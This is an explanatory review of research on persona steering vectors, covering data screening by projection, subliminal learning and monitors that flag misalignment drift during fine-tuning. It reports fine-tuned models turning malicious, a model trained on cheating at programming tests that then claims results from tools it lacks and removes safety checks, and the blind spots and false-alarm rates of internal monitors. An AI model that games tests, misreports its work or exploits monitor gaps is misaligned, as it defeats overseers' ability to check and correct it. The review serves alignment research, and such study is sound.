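The format of the prompts affects the direction too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared three formats: their descriptions of Alex, dialogues in which he speaks next, and short stories for the model to continue. They extracted an evil direction from each format and tested it on all three. The table gives the average rise in OLMo-3-7B's evil score with steering. Without steering, the model scored below 2 in every format.

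| Direction extracted from | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Stories | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

All the increases except the 3.7 were statistically significant. The directions were clearly different, with a cosine below 0.5 between any two, but each worked in formats it didn't come from. In OLMo, the test format mattered more than the source of the direction. In Apertus, the strongest direction for each test format was the one extracted from that format, and the dialogue direction scored 18.6 on dialogues but only 5.3 on stories. Some of the difference between the directions may come from the filter, which kept 72% of the answer pairs for descriptions, 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues.

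### Why different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical reason. A language model chooses its next token by giving every possible token a score, called a logit. For a small push of strength *α* along a vector *v*, the change in the logits is approximately

*α J v*,

where *J*, the Jacobian, is a table showing how much each logit responds to each number in the residual stream. Suppose that the later layers ignore some direction *n*, so that *J n* = 0. Then

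*J* (*v* + *n*) = *J v* + *J n* = *J v*,

and *v* + *n* steers exactly as *v* does. Since *n* can have any length, infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and nobody can tell from the model's output which of them is the "real" one.

In the toy residual stream with two numbers, suppose that the later layers use only the first number. Adding (2, 1) or (2, −5) then has the same effect on the output, although the two vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.08. But the activation (0, 3) has a projection of 1.34 on (2, 1) and −2.79 on (2, −5), so a monitor using the first vector would indicate the trait and a monitor using the second would indicate its opposite. Success at steering therefore does not show that a direction will work as a monitor.

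Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on a Llama model and a Qwen model with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness but not evil. They added random vectors at right angles to each steering vector and scored the output with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the usual 0.2 limit for a negligible effect. They also compared each difference of means with the direction along which the activations varied most. The two directions had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but produced similar scores.

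These experiments support a weaker conclusion than the mathematics does. When an added vector was as long as the steering vector, it often changed the logits nearly as much as steering had. For politeness in Qwen, the added vector changed them by 52.95 and steering by 53.14. For truthfulness and agreeableness, the difference in classifier scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations on some prompts. Two vectors can also look equivalent because neither has much effect.

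The experiments suggest that many vectors can produce the same trait score while changing the text in different ways. With a trait as broad as evil, one vector might make the answers crueller and another greedier. The directions from the three formats are a mild example, since they brought out somewhat different mixes of motives.

### Why the same vector works on one prompt and fails on another

Individual answers varied widely around the averages in the table of formats. The average rise of 11.2 points had a standard deviation of 26.5, which means many answers must have barely changed while others changed a lot.

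Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were early to document this problem. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with two chat models that are now old, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question they measured

logit of the trait's answer − logit of the other answer

at seven steering strengths and fitted a straight line. A positive slope means that steering works on that question, and a negative slope means that it does the opposite of what the researchers wanted. In several sets, almost half the questions had a negative slope.

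Some of this variation was unrelated to the trait. Steering often worked better when the trait's answer was option A, or "Yes", and which label worked better differed between datasets. Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the extraction data, so balancing alone doesn't solve the problem. When they changed the system prompt or the user's message, most vectors still worked but usually less well, and a few traits were very sensitive to wording.

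Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried seven types of prompt for extracting steering vectors. All seven worked on average, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual questions, and none was clearly best. Each pair of training examples gives its own difference in activations, and steering worked better when these differences pointed the same way, so disagreement among them is a useful warning sign. For example, if one pair gives (4, 0) and another gives (0, 4), the average is (2, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each of them. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of example were well separated.

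In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis that extends this work, Braun (2026) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent a behaviour. This is a concern for the evil direction, because its extraction instructions combine hatred, deception and pleasure in pain. Before steering, a developer could compute the agreement separately for each of the five pairs of instructions. Low agreement between them would be a reason to split the trait into several directions.

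### Directions that read better than they steer

A direction can also be good at detecting a trait and poor at changing it. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. This gave every character a score on the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. The model then answered ordinary questions in character, and they fitted the equation

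*s* = *w · a* + *b*,

where *s* is the score, *a* the average activation for characters with that score, *w* the direction and *b* a constant. The directions cleanly separated adjectives that describe people high in a trait from adjectives that describe people low in it, although the model had not seen these adjectives when they fitted the equation.

Steering was less successful. When the model had to pick five of ten statements about itself, steering along the extraversion direction changed its picks from introverted to extraverted ones. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength. It also changed little in open-ended answers, such as an account of a difficult decision.

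A direction can predict a trait if activations along it vary with the trait, but steering works only if changing those activations affects what the later layers compute. The test with adjectives put a personality word in the prompt, so the direction may have reflected what the model had just read. An evil direction of this kind would respond to a villain's speech pasted in by a user, regardless of what the model then wrote.

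The gap may be smaller than these results suggest. Frising and Balcells added their directions only at the last token of the prompt, and they judged the open-ended answers by eye, without a score. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added theirs at every token of the answer, which should have more effect on a long text. Still, a direction needs separate tests for reading and steering.

### Checks for a new direction

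Testing a direction on held-out prompts is the minimum, and the standard procedure already sets aside twenty questions for this. Since prompts differ in format, the test should include dialogues and stories as well as new questions. It should also report the share of prompts on which the score fell, because a vector can have a good average effect even if it often moves the score in the wrong direction.

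Control directions test whether any vector of the same size would have the same effect. Besides random vectors, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a shuffled control, which they built by taking the same evil and harmless answers, swapping each label with a probability of one half and recomputing the difference. Across four traits and five checkpoints, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times the effect of the controls, and no control raised the evil score. Because the shuffled vector comes from the same text, this rules out the possibility that any split of that text would work. Comparing the real vector with either control doesn't show whether it represents a hostile tone or a hostile disposition. Zeng and colleagues ran neither control, so their results don't show how much of the steering they measured was specific to each trait.

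Researchers should also test several layers for each model. Steering was most often strongest at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The size of the effect also varies between models. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one extraction procedure on several models. For a trait they call extroverted feeling, steering could move the questionnaire score across a range of 52.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 7) but only 19.9 points in Qwen3-8B (layer 12). Choosing the best of many layers on the test questions themselves would exaggerate the effect, so Tan and colleagues chose theirs on a separate set.

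Researchers should repeat both the filtering and the scoring with a second judge. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new vectors had cosines of at least 0.93 with the old ones for the same trait. The choice of judge therefore hardly affected the directions, but it affected the results more. Of the three formats, the dialogue direction had the weakest average effect on OLMo with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and the strongest with DeepSeek. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as their judge, so it graded its own answers. They compared it with GPT-4.1-mini on answers from another model and found similar trends for three traits, but this doesn't rule out a bias in gpt-oss-20b towards its own writing.

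GPT-4.1-mini agreed closely with two human raters, but the comparison was easy. One rater agreed with it about which answer was more evil in 28 of 30 pairs, and the other in 29. In every pair, GPT-4.1-mini had scored one answer below 20 and the other above 70. A harder test would pair a cruel answer with one that is merely greedy.

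## Screening training data by projection

A developer who discovers after fine-tuning that a model has become malicious has already paid for the training run. Persona directions can be used to check the data first, because a model can process a training example without updating its weights. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), "Persona Vectors" proposed projecting training data onto its directions to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning.

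### Projection difference

A training example has a prompt *x* and a response *y*. The developer feeds both to the model, averages the activations over the response and projects the average onto the evil direction. The model then writes its own answer, *y*′, to the same prompt, and the developer scores that answer too. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the score for one example as

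*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *a* is the average activation over a response. Dividing by the length of *v* gives the same units as before, and averaging over all *N* examples gives the projection difference of the dataset:

(1/*N*) Σ [*a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ′)] · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

If the training responses have an average projection of 5.2 onto the evil direction and the model's own answers have 3.1, the difference is 2.1. Because the difference is positive, learning to write like the training data would probably push the model towards evil.

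The subtraction matters because the activation at each token depends on all the text before it, including the prompt. A question about poisoning can raise the projection of even a careful answer. Suppose a developer compares two datasets:

| Dataset | Training responses | Model's own answers | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober answers about murder cases | 5.9 | 6.0 | −0.1 |
| Harmful tips about gardening | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

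The murder cases look far worse than the gardening tips by raw projection, but the gardening tips are the greater concern, because the murder cases would teach the model almost nothing it doesn't already do.

The baseline also accounts for unwanted behavior that the model already shows. Qwen2.5-7B flatters users to some extent before any fine-tuning. When Kowal and colleagues screened data for flattery, projection difference performed best of four methods on two of their datasets. They suggest that it helped identify the examples that would increase the model's flattery above its existing level.

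They also derive the score from a more principled one. An influence function estimates how training on one example would change some behaviour. If the behaviour is the model's projection onto *v* for a test question, the influence is

*g*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*.

Here *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training response, and ∇*L* describes how the loss depends on each weight. The vector *g* describes how the projection depends on each weight, and the matrix *H* corrects for the curvature of the loss. Kowal and colleagues call this full version Concept Influence. To reduce the computation, they first ignore the curvature, then ignore how the weights connect the training example to the test question. This leaves *v* · ∇ₐ*L*, where ∇ₐ*L* describes how the loss depends on the activations at one layer. They treat ∇ₐ*L* as proportional to the gap between the training response's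 activations and those of the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference. Ignoring the connection between the training example and the test question probably causes the most error when the two are about very different things.

### Whole datasets and single examples

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the projection difference as a way to flag individual examples, including some that content filters based on language models miss. Flagging individual examples is harder than ranking whole datasets. Suppose that example scores average 2.1, with a standard deviation of 10. A single example with a score of 2.1 is then unremarkable, but the average over 5,000 examples has a standard error of 10/√5000, or about 0.14, so the dataset as a whole is clearly suspicious.

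An average can also hide a small number of bad examples. If 1% of the examples in a dataset have a projection difference of 20 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.2. Developers can compare averages to choose between datasets, but they have to read the highest-scoring examples to find contamination.

### The cost of baseline answers

Writing a fresh answer to every prompt takes time. Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples:

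| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Raw projection, without baseline answers | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these speeds, a million examples would take about 16 hours by raw projection, 39 hours by projection difference, and 13 or 14 days by either of the other two methods. Those methods also need the matrix *H*⁻¹, which the timings leave out.

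Skipping the baseline saves compute, but it brings back the problem with dark prompts. Scoring a random sample is probably better for ranking whole datasets. With the same standard deviation of 10, a sample of 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.32, which is small enough to detect a difference of 2.1. Preference data already contain a rejected answer to each prompt, so Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, subtract its activations from the preferred answer's instead of generating a baseline.

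### Removing data and training again

The best test of a score is to remove the examples it ranks highest, retrain the model and measure the trait. Kowal and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets covering extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and school maths with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the worst 10–20% could make a model much more evil than training on the full mixture.

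Concept Influence gave the best results for evil in Qwen. The two projection methods beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions but did much worse on the maths.

Kowal and colleagues also tried a more realistic dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, which is human-written and roughly 2–3% toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on it and measured how evil the resulting model was and how well it followed instructions over several turns.

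| Training data | Evil score | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 38 |
| Full dataset | 2.3 | 67 |
| Safest 5% by raw projection | 0.8 | 67 |

Raw projection did best here, despite its weakness with dark prompts. It may throw out many good answers to them, but this hardly matters if 5% of the data is enough to teach the skill. A developer with little data couldn't discard so many useful examples. The evil scores are also all close to the bottom of a 100-point scale, so the improvement is small in absolute terms.

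### Projection against a language-model judge

A developer could instead ask a language model to read the data and remove whatever looks harmful. Xiao and Aranguri compared the two approaches on the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 7B. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests it had previously refused if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit.

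They averaged the difference in activations between a harmful answer and a harmless one across 150 prompts that triggered this behaviour. The resulting direction represents harmful compliance, which is not necessarily malicious. They ranked the training pairs by their cosine similarity to this direction, removed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained from the same starting point. The judge instead ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one. A third method used gradients. When no pairs were removed, 7.63% of answers to the test prompts were harmful.

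| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | none |
| Activation direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |

The judge was better at finding the worst 3,000 pairs, but the direction was better at finding the worst 30,000, about 8% of the data. Its 0.75-point lead there could be chance, since random removal alone gave results 1.5 points apart. It is safer to conclude that the direction did about as well as the judge and cost much less. Removing the data barely affected the model's scores in maths and instruction following.

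The comparison is biased in favour of the direction in two ways. The $30 excludes the cost of building the direction, which meant sampling 100 answers to each of 8,000 prompts under several conditions. Xiao and Aranguri also needed answers from the finished model, so they could screen the data only after training on it once. With a ready-made evil direction, a developer can skip that first run but has to guess in advance which trait will cause trouble.

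The ranking also showed that many top-ranked pairs were labelled the wrong way round, with the preferred answer complying with a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. Swapping the labels on 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers to 1.66%, but the maths score fell from 72.5 to 68.2.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared a different internal score, influence, with the harmful-text classifier WildGuard. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the data changed little, and so did removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful. Removing the 20% with the most influence reduced misalignment to about 40%. This suggests that the advice that looks most harmful is not always the advice that spreads misalignment most.

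When Paulo and colleagues mixed good advice with bad, the WildGuard classifier ranked a random bad example above a random good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for the influence score. They give conflicting accounts of which method then reduced misalignment more. They computed influence from gradients, without a persona direction, so their results don't show that projection would find the same examples. It makes sense to run an ordinary classifier first and use internal scores on the examples it passes.

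### Harm that the wording does not show

Projection would be most valuable on data that looks innocent. Some of the bad medical advice in Kowal's tests looks almost innocent. One answer sympathises with a diabetic user's burnout, then recommends skipping every third insulin dose. The projection methods performed well on this dataset despite the warm tone, which suggests that an evil direction responds to more than menacing wording. But the harmless answers also contain more warnings and referrals to doctors, so the direction may have detected the bad answers' lack of caution.

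Insecure code is a well-known dataset but a fairly weak test of projection screening. Training on the half-insecure mixture gave Qwen an evil score of only about 1 and didn't misalign Llama at all, so a low projection difference for the whole dataset could be a correct prediction for these models. However, training on a subset chosen by attribution scores raised Qwen's evil score about tenfold, so a few examples were still dangerous.

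Projection did worst on the maths dataset. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The wrong answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, for a total of 144 clips rather than 72. There is no obvious malice in this error, but *Knowingly Wrong* reports that "Persona Vectors" found that evil increased after training on invalid maths solutions. Raw projection sometimes failed completely to identify the bad examples in Kowal's tests, and projection difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is safe if its subject is far from the material used to derive the evil direction.

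### Number sequences

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a harder case still. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of owls, continues sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out any reference to the trait, and a judge would find nothing to object to in a sequence such as "845, 778, 982". But when the researchers fine-tune a "student" copy of the original model on the numbers, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) says that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

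In principle, projection has a better chance. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) found that telling the teacher to love cats acts much like adding a steering vector to its activations, and that a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar vector. They compared the teacher's numbers with ordinary ones from the same model, much as projection difference compares a response with a baseline. Averaged over 1,024 prompts, the training gradient on the teacher's numbers had a small but consistent component along the vector. A signal this weak probably couldn't flag a single sequence, but it might show up in a whole dataset's average.

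Another measurement by Blank and colleagues could serve as a screening score. Adding the teacher's vector to the original model made it better at predicting the teacher's numbers. A developer could similarly steer a model towards evil and check whether a dataset becomes easier for it to predict. However, they mostly studied preferences for animals, and evil may affect a dataset differently.

The developer would have to run this check on the model about to be fine-tuned, because vectors from an OLMo model made numbers written by Qwen harder to predict. Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student to come from the same model, which makes this less of a limitation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports an exception, in which traits passed between different models when the training prompts covered a broad range of subjects.

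Whether a dataset is risky also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights. The same dataset could therefore be risky in one training run and harmless in another, but a score computed from the data alone would be the same for both.

### Villains and crime fiction

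A filter based on a "toxic persona" feature could also remove a lot of literature, even though a novel can be full of cruelty without making a chatbot trained on it cruel. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the feature Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested whether that material is dangerous. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each document activated 23 sparse-autoencoder features that caused misalignment when used for steering. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. A filter based on these features might therefore remove victims' testimony.

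For three of the features, they then used a language model to turn the documents into training examples. In one version the model tidied up the human text and kept its content and tone, and in the other it used the document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table gives the highest misalignment rates for Gemma 3 27B.

| Training examples | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
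|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, tidied up | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| New questions and answers based on the documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |

The human-written text mostly damaged the model's coherence. New pairs based on random documents produced 3.96% misaligned answers, so the villainous content mattered, but only when it came as an assistant's answer or in a language model's phrasing. Vetter and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of these two factors. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role, which a story about somebody else doesn't do.

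Fine-tuning on each feature's top 1,000 documents in raw form made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, as the scores had predicted. However, these increases didn't produce coherent misaligned behaviour.

Vetter and colleagues ranked documents by activation without subtracting a baseline. Projection difference should work better on fiction if the prompt asks for the same kind of content. When the prompt requests a villain's speech, the model's own answer will also contain a villain, so subtracting its projection removes most of the villain's effect on the score. With a vague prompt such as "Tell me about this", the model writes something bland, and the story still scores as malicious. Before screening fiction, a developer should therefore pair each passage with a prompt that requests that kind of passage.

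## Flagging drift during fine-tuning

Besides screening the data to predict what training will do, a developer can measure the model's activations at intervals during fine-tuning to see how it is changing. Researchers call movement along a persona direction "drift", a term they also use for changes within a conversation. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), "Persona Vectors" found that its directions predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. An alarm based on these directions could help developers stop a bad run early, but it would be useful only if it didn't also stop too many good runs.

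### Measuring the shift

The developer saves a checkpoint every so often and runs the same prompts through each one. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this every 10 training steps with 115 prompts on subjects such as neural networks, loneliness and favourite music. For each prompt they read the activation at a single position, the final input token, which comes just before the model starts its answer. If *h*ₖ(*x*ᵢ) is this activation for prompt *x*ᵢ at checkpoint *k*, the average over *N* prompts is

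*h̄*ₖ = (1/*N*) Σ *h*ₖ(*x*ᵢ),

and the shift along a direction *v* is

Δ*s*ₖ = (*h̄*ₖ − *h̄*₀) · *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *h̄*₀ is the average for the starting model. In the toy case with the direction (3, 4), suppose that training moves the average from (2, 1) to (3, 2). The projection rises from 2 to 3.4, so the shift is 1.4. Nghiem and colleagues also divide by the length of the starting average, here √5, which gives 0.63. They need this step to compare models, because typical activations in one of their four models were about 80 times as long as in another.

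The text up to the final input token is the same at every checkpoint, so any change in the activation there must come from the weights. Checking this token also takes little compute, because the model doesn't have to generate anything. But the check may miss a trait that only appears later, such as in the third paragraph of an answer. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI instead averaged over every token outside the system message, including the answer if the conversation has one.

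### Setting the threshold

The simplest way to set an alarm threshold is to fine-tune the model on several harmless datasets and measure how far it drifts. If the developer puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of those measurements, about 5% of similar harmless checkpoints will exceed it. This method requires no examples of malicious training, but it doesn't estimate how many malicious runs the alarm would miss.

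Nghiem and colleagues built an alarm for misalignment during fine-tuning. They extracted seven directions from each starting model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. They then fine-tuned the models on four calibration datasets, measured the percentage of misaligned answers at each checkpoint, and fitted a predictor of that percentage based on the model's shifts along the seven directions. The alarm goes off when the predicted percentage is above 6%.

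The 6% threshold was chosen using only the calibration runs. It lies between the roughly 1.4% expected from noise in an untouched model and the roughly 8% at which misalignment becomes noticeable. A 5% threshold did slightly better on the selection criterion, which gave more weight to avoiding false alarms, but it missed 16.0% of dangerous checkpoints in cross-validation, compared with 8.4% at 6%.

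The outcomes are noisy because each checkpoint answered only 72 questions and GPT-4o judged the answers. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint with four misaligned answers (5.6%) counts as safe, and one with five (6.9%) counts as dangerous. Some of the alarm's errors near the threshold may therefore come from wrong labels.

### How well the alarms work

The test used three new datasets: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues also rebuilt the evil direction from "Persona Vectors" for each model and fitted the same kinds of predictor to it.

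| Measurement | Predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Evil direction | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Evil direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Size of shift in any direction | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

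The evil direction contains a good deal of information about misalignment, but using it to detect dangerous checkpoints means either flagging a quarter of the safe ones or missing about a seventh of the dangerous ones. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can respond to combinations of shifts, does much better using the seven traits. A linear predictor using the same traits loses most of this advantage.

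None of the seven traits is malice, and a version of the alarm that used only the honesty direction missed just 2.8% of the dangerous checkpoints. An alarm can evidently predict misaligned answers very well without measuring any wish to hurt people, so its success is little evidence of whether the model has acquired such a wish.

In a control experiment, the alarm responded to more than the amount of training. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o write safety-conscious stories for the same prompts as a set of reckless stories about extreme sports. In a Llama model, training on the safe stories moved the seven-trait profile 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment was 21% as high. The actual misalignment rates were 0% after training on the safe stories and 22.2% after training on the reckless ones.

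However, the alarm's accuracy depends heavily on the calibration data. The risky financial advice resembles the bad medical advice used to fit the predictor. When the calibration data excluded all the harmful-advice datasets but kept the reckless sports stories, the alarm missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. Without the sports stories as well, it missed 68%. This type of alarm needs enough examples of dangerous training in advance, which is a problem if the developer is worried about a kind of malice that nobody has produced yet.

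The alarm also gives little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the answers passed 6% four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. Its main advantage over questioning the model is that nobody has to generate and judge 72 answers at every checkpoint.

### When most runs are harmless

Nearly half the checkpoints in that test were dangerous. A company that fine-tunes models for ordinary customers would presumably see far fewer. Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 are malicious, and that an alarm detects 90% of them and falsely flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 malicious runs and 0.05 × 990 = 49.5 harmless ones. The share of flagged runs that are malicious is

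9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, most flagged runs are benign, because there are 99 benign runs for every malicious one. For half the flagged runs to be malicious, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The table shows the test's error rates applied to the same 1,000 runs, as if each rate held for a whole run.

| Alarm | Malicious runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flagged runs that are malicious |
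|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| Evil direction, linear predictor | 9.6 | 252 | 4% |
| Seven traits, random forest | 9.8 | 20 | 33% |

In the test itself, 77% of the evil direction's flags were correct. The drop to 4% comes entirely from the rarity of malicious runs.

Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Nghiem and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints in each run. If each checkpoint had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run would have a 49% chance of at least one. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so the real figure should be lower, but a developer still has to measure false alarms per run. All five false alarms in the study came from runs that later became dangerous, and none came from the 12 runs that stayed harmless. This is encouraging, but no false alarms in 12 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as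 22% per run, and all 12 used the number sequences.

An alarm can still be useful when only 15% of the runs it flags are malicious. The developer examines about 59 runs instead of 1,000 and finds nine of the ten malicious ones. Suppose a second test, such as a long set of questions, also detects 90% of malicious runs and falsely flags 5% of the others. If its errors are independent of the alarm's, 77% of the runs that both flag are malicious. But if the developer fitted the alarm to predict that test's results, the two will tend to make the same mistakes. The second test should therefore include something different, such as choices with real downsides.

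### OpenAI's comparison before and after training

All these alarms require the developer to choose in advance which directions to watch. Wang and colleagues instead searched for directions that had changed during fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with at most 64 features active on any token. They then ran 44 prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning and measured the change in each feature's average activation. The "toxic persona" feature had the tenth-largest average increase across nine misaligned models, and it controlled misalignment more strongly than any other feature they tested.

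To find out what the feature represents, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most. In web documents, this was mainly speech by morally dubious characters, including two wartime airmen chatting happily about shooting at mansions. In chat logs, it was offensive passages and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions). The feature was especially active on jailbreaks that gave the model a new character to play. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 at separating these from ordinary requests and 0.93 at separating them from other jailbreaks. When the researchers artificially increased the feature's activity, GPT-4o answered like a comically evil villain.

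This evidence fits the idea that the feature represents a type of character better than the idea that it represents a preference for other people's losses. Steering with the feature made the model recommend more illegal actions but not give more wrong facts, so the feature doesn't explain all the bad behavior. Training may strengthen the feature simply because the feature helps the model predict the bad answers. Adding the feature's direction to the original model reduced its prediction error on every dataset of wrong advice.

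The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the normal ones across the advice and code datasets. Even the average over a single prompt was enough to classify the models accurately. But the researchers had selected the feature using many of the same misaligned models, and they didn't test a fixed threshold on new models. The perfect separation is therefore weaker evidence than Nghiem's results on new datasets.

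More impressively, the feature rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score, the ordinary test, stayed at 0%. That score rose above zero only when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar claim for CANARY, another monitor of internal states. Its developer reports that a harmful share below 7.5% has no visible effect on a model's output.

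Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tests. The resulting model scored 0% on misalignment, yet its toxic persona feature became more active. In other tests, the model had become more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks. The feature was a useful warning here, but it may not have caused the false claims about tools, since steering with it did not increase them.

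The feature's activation stayed low in one group of models that gave some misaligned answers. These models were fine-tuned on human-written code and answers, both good and bad. One of them, trained on harmless Python functions, advised a user with a trespassing neighbour to urinate on the lawn "to assert dominance". The misaligned answers appeared along with garbled ones, and bad data produced only slightly more misaligned answers than good data. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. If so, the low activation was correct, but a developer would still need another test to catch the bad answers.

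Brief retraining nearly eliminated misaligned answers from the model that had learned from insecure code. After 35 steps on secure code, about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, and the researchers call the one remaining case ambiguous. The same number of steps on good health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. However, the toxic persona feature did not return to its original level after the health training, and that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original levels after 180 steps. A developer who stops retraining when the main misalignment score reaches zero could therefore leave part of the problem in place.

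### Fixed directions and discovered features

If developers choose a persona direction in advance, they can compute a single number for it at every checkpoint and know which trait that number measures. However, the direction can miss behaviour that the trait's description left out. For example, the evil direction may miss hostility towards other AI systems.

Comparing a model's features before and after fine-tuning can reveal changes that developers didn't think to look for. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that the largest fall was in a feature associated with the chatbot's usual role. This feature is most active at the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. In a normal model, suppressing the features that had this restorative effect often caused little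 misalignment, so they seem to protect against bad behaviour more than their absence causes it. A developer who monitors only for a rise in evil traits could miss the loss of this protection.

It can be hard to know what a discovered feature means. The ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment included sarcasm in fiction, understatement, scathing reviews and first-person narrative. Wang and colleagues found that training on subtly wrong advice tends to activate the "understatement" feature, but a developer who saw it rise after training on medical advice could easily dismiss it as a change in writing style. The researchers also knew which behaviour they were looking for when they picked out these features.

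Another ranking of features used only the training examples, without the prompts that revealed misalignment. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. Someone using this ranking would have had to interpret dozens of features to find these four, and prove by other means that they mattered. It makes sense to use fixed directions for routine checks and save the full comparison for flagged runs, plus a random sample of the others to look for problems the routine checks miss.

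### Whether the direction keeps its meaning

Fine-tuning can change both how a model represents a trait and what its later layers do with that representation. Suppose malice lay along *v* before training but now lies along a new direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to *v*. A shift of 5 units along the new direction then measures as only 4 units along *v*. Measuring along *v* can also overstate the shift toward malice if it picks up a harmless change, such as a more formal style.

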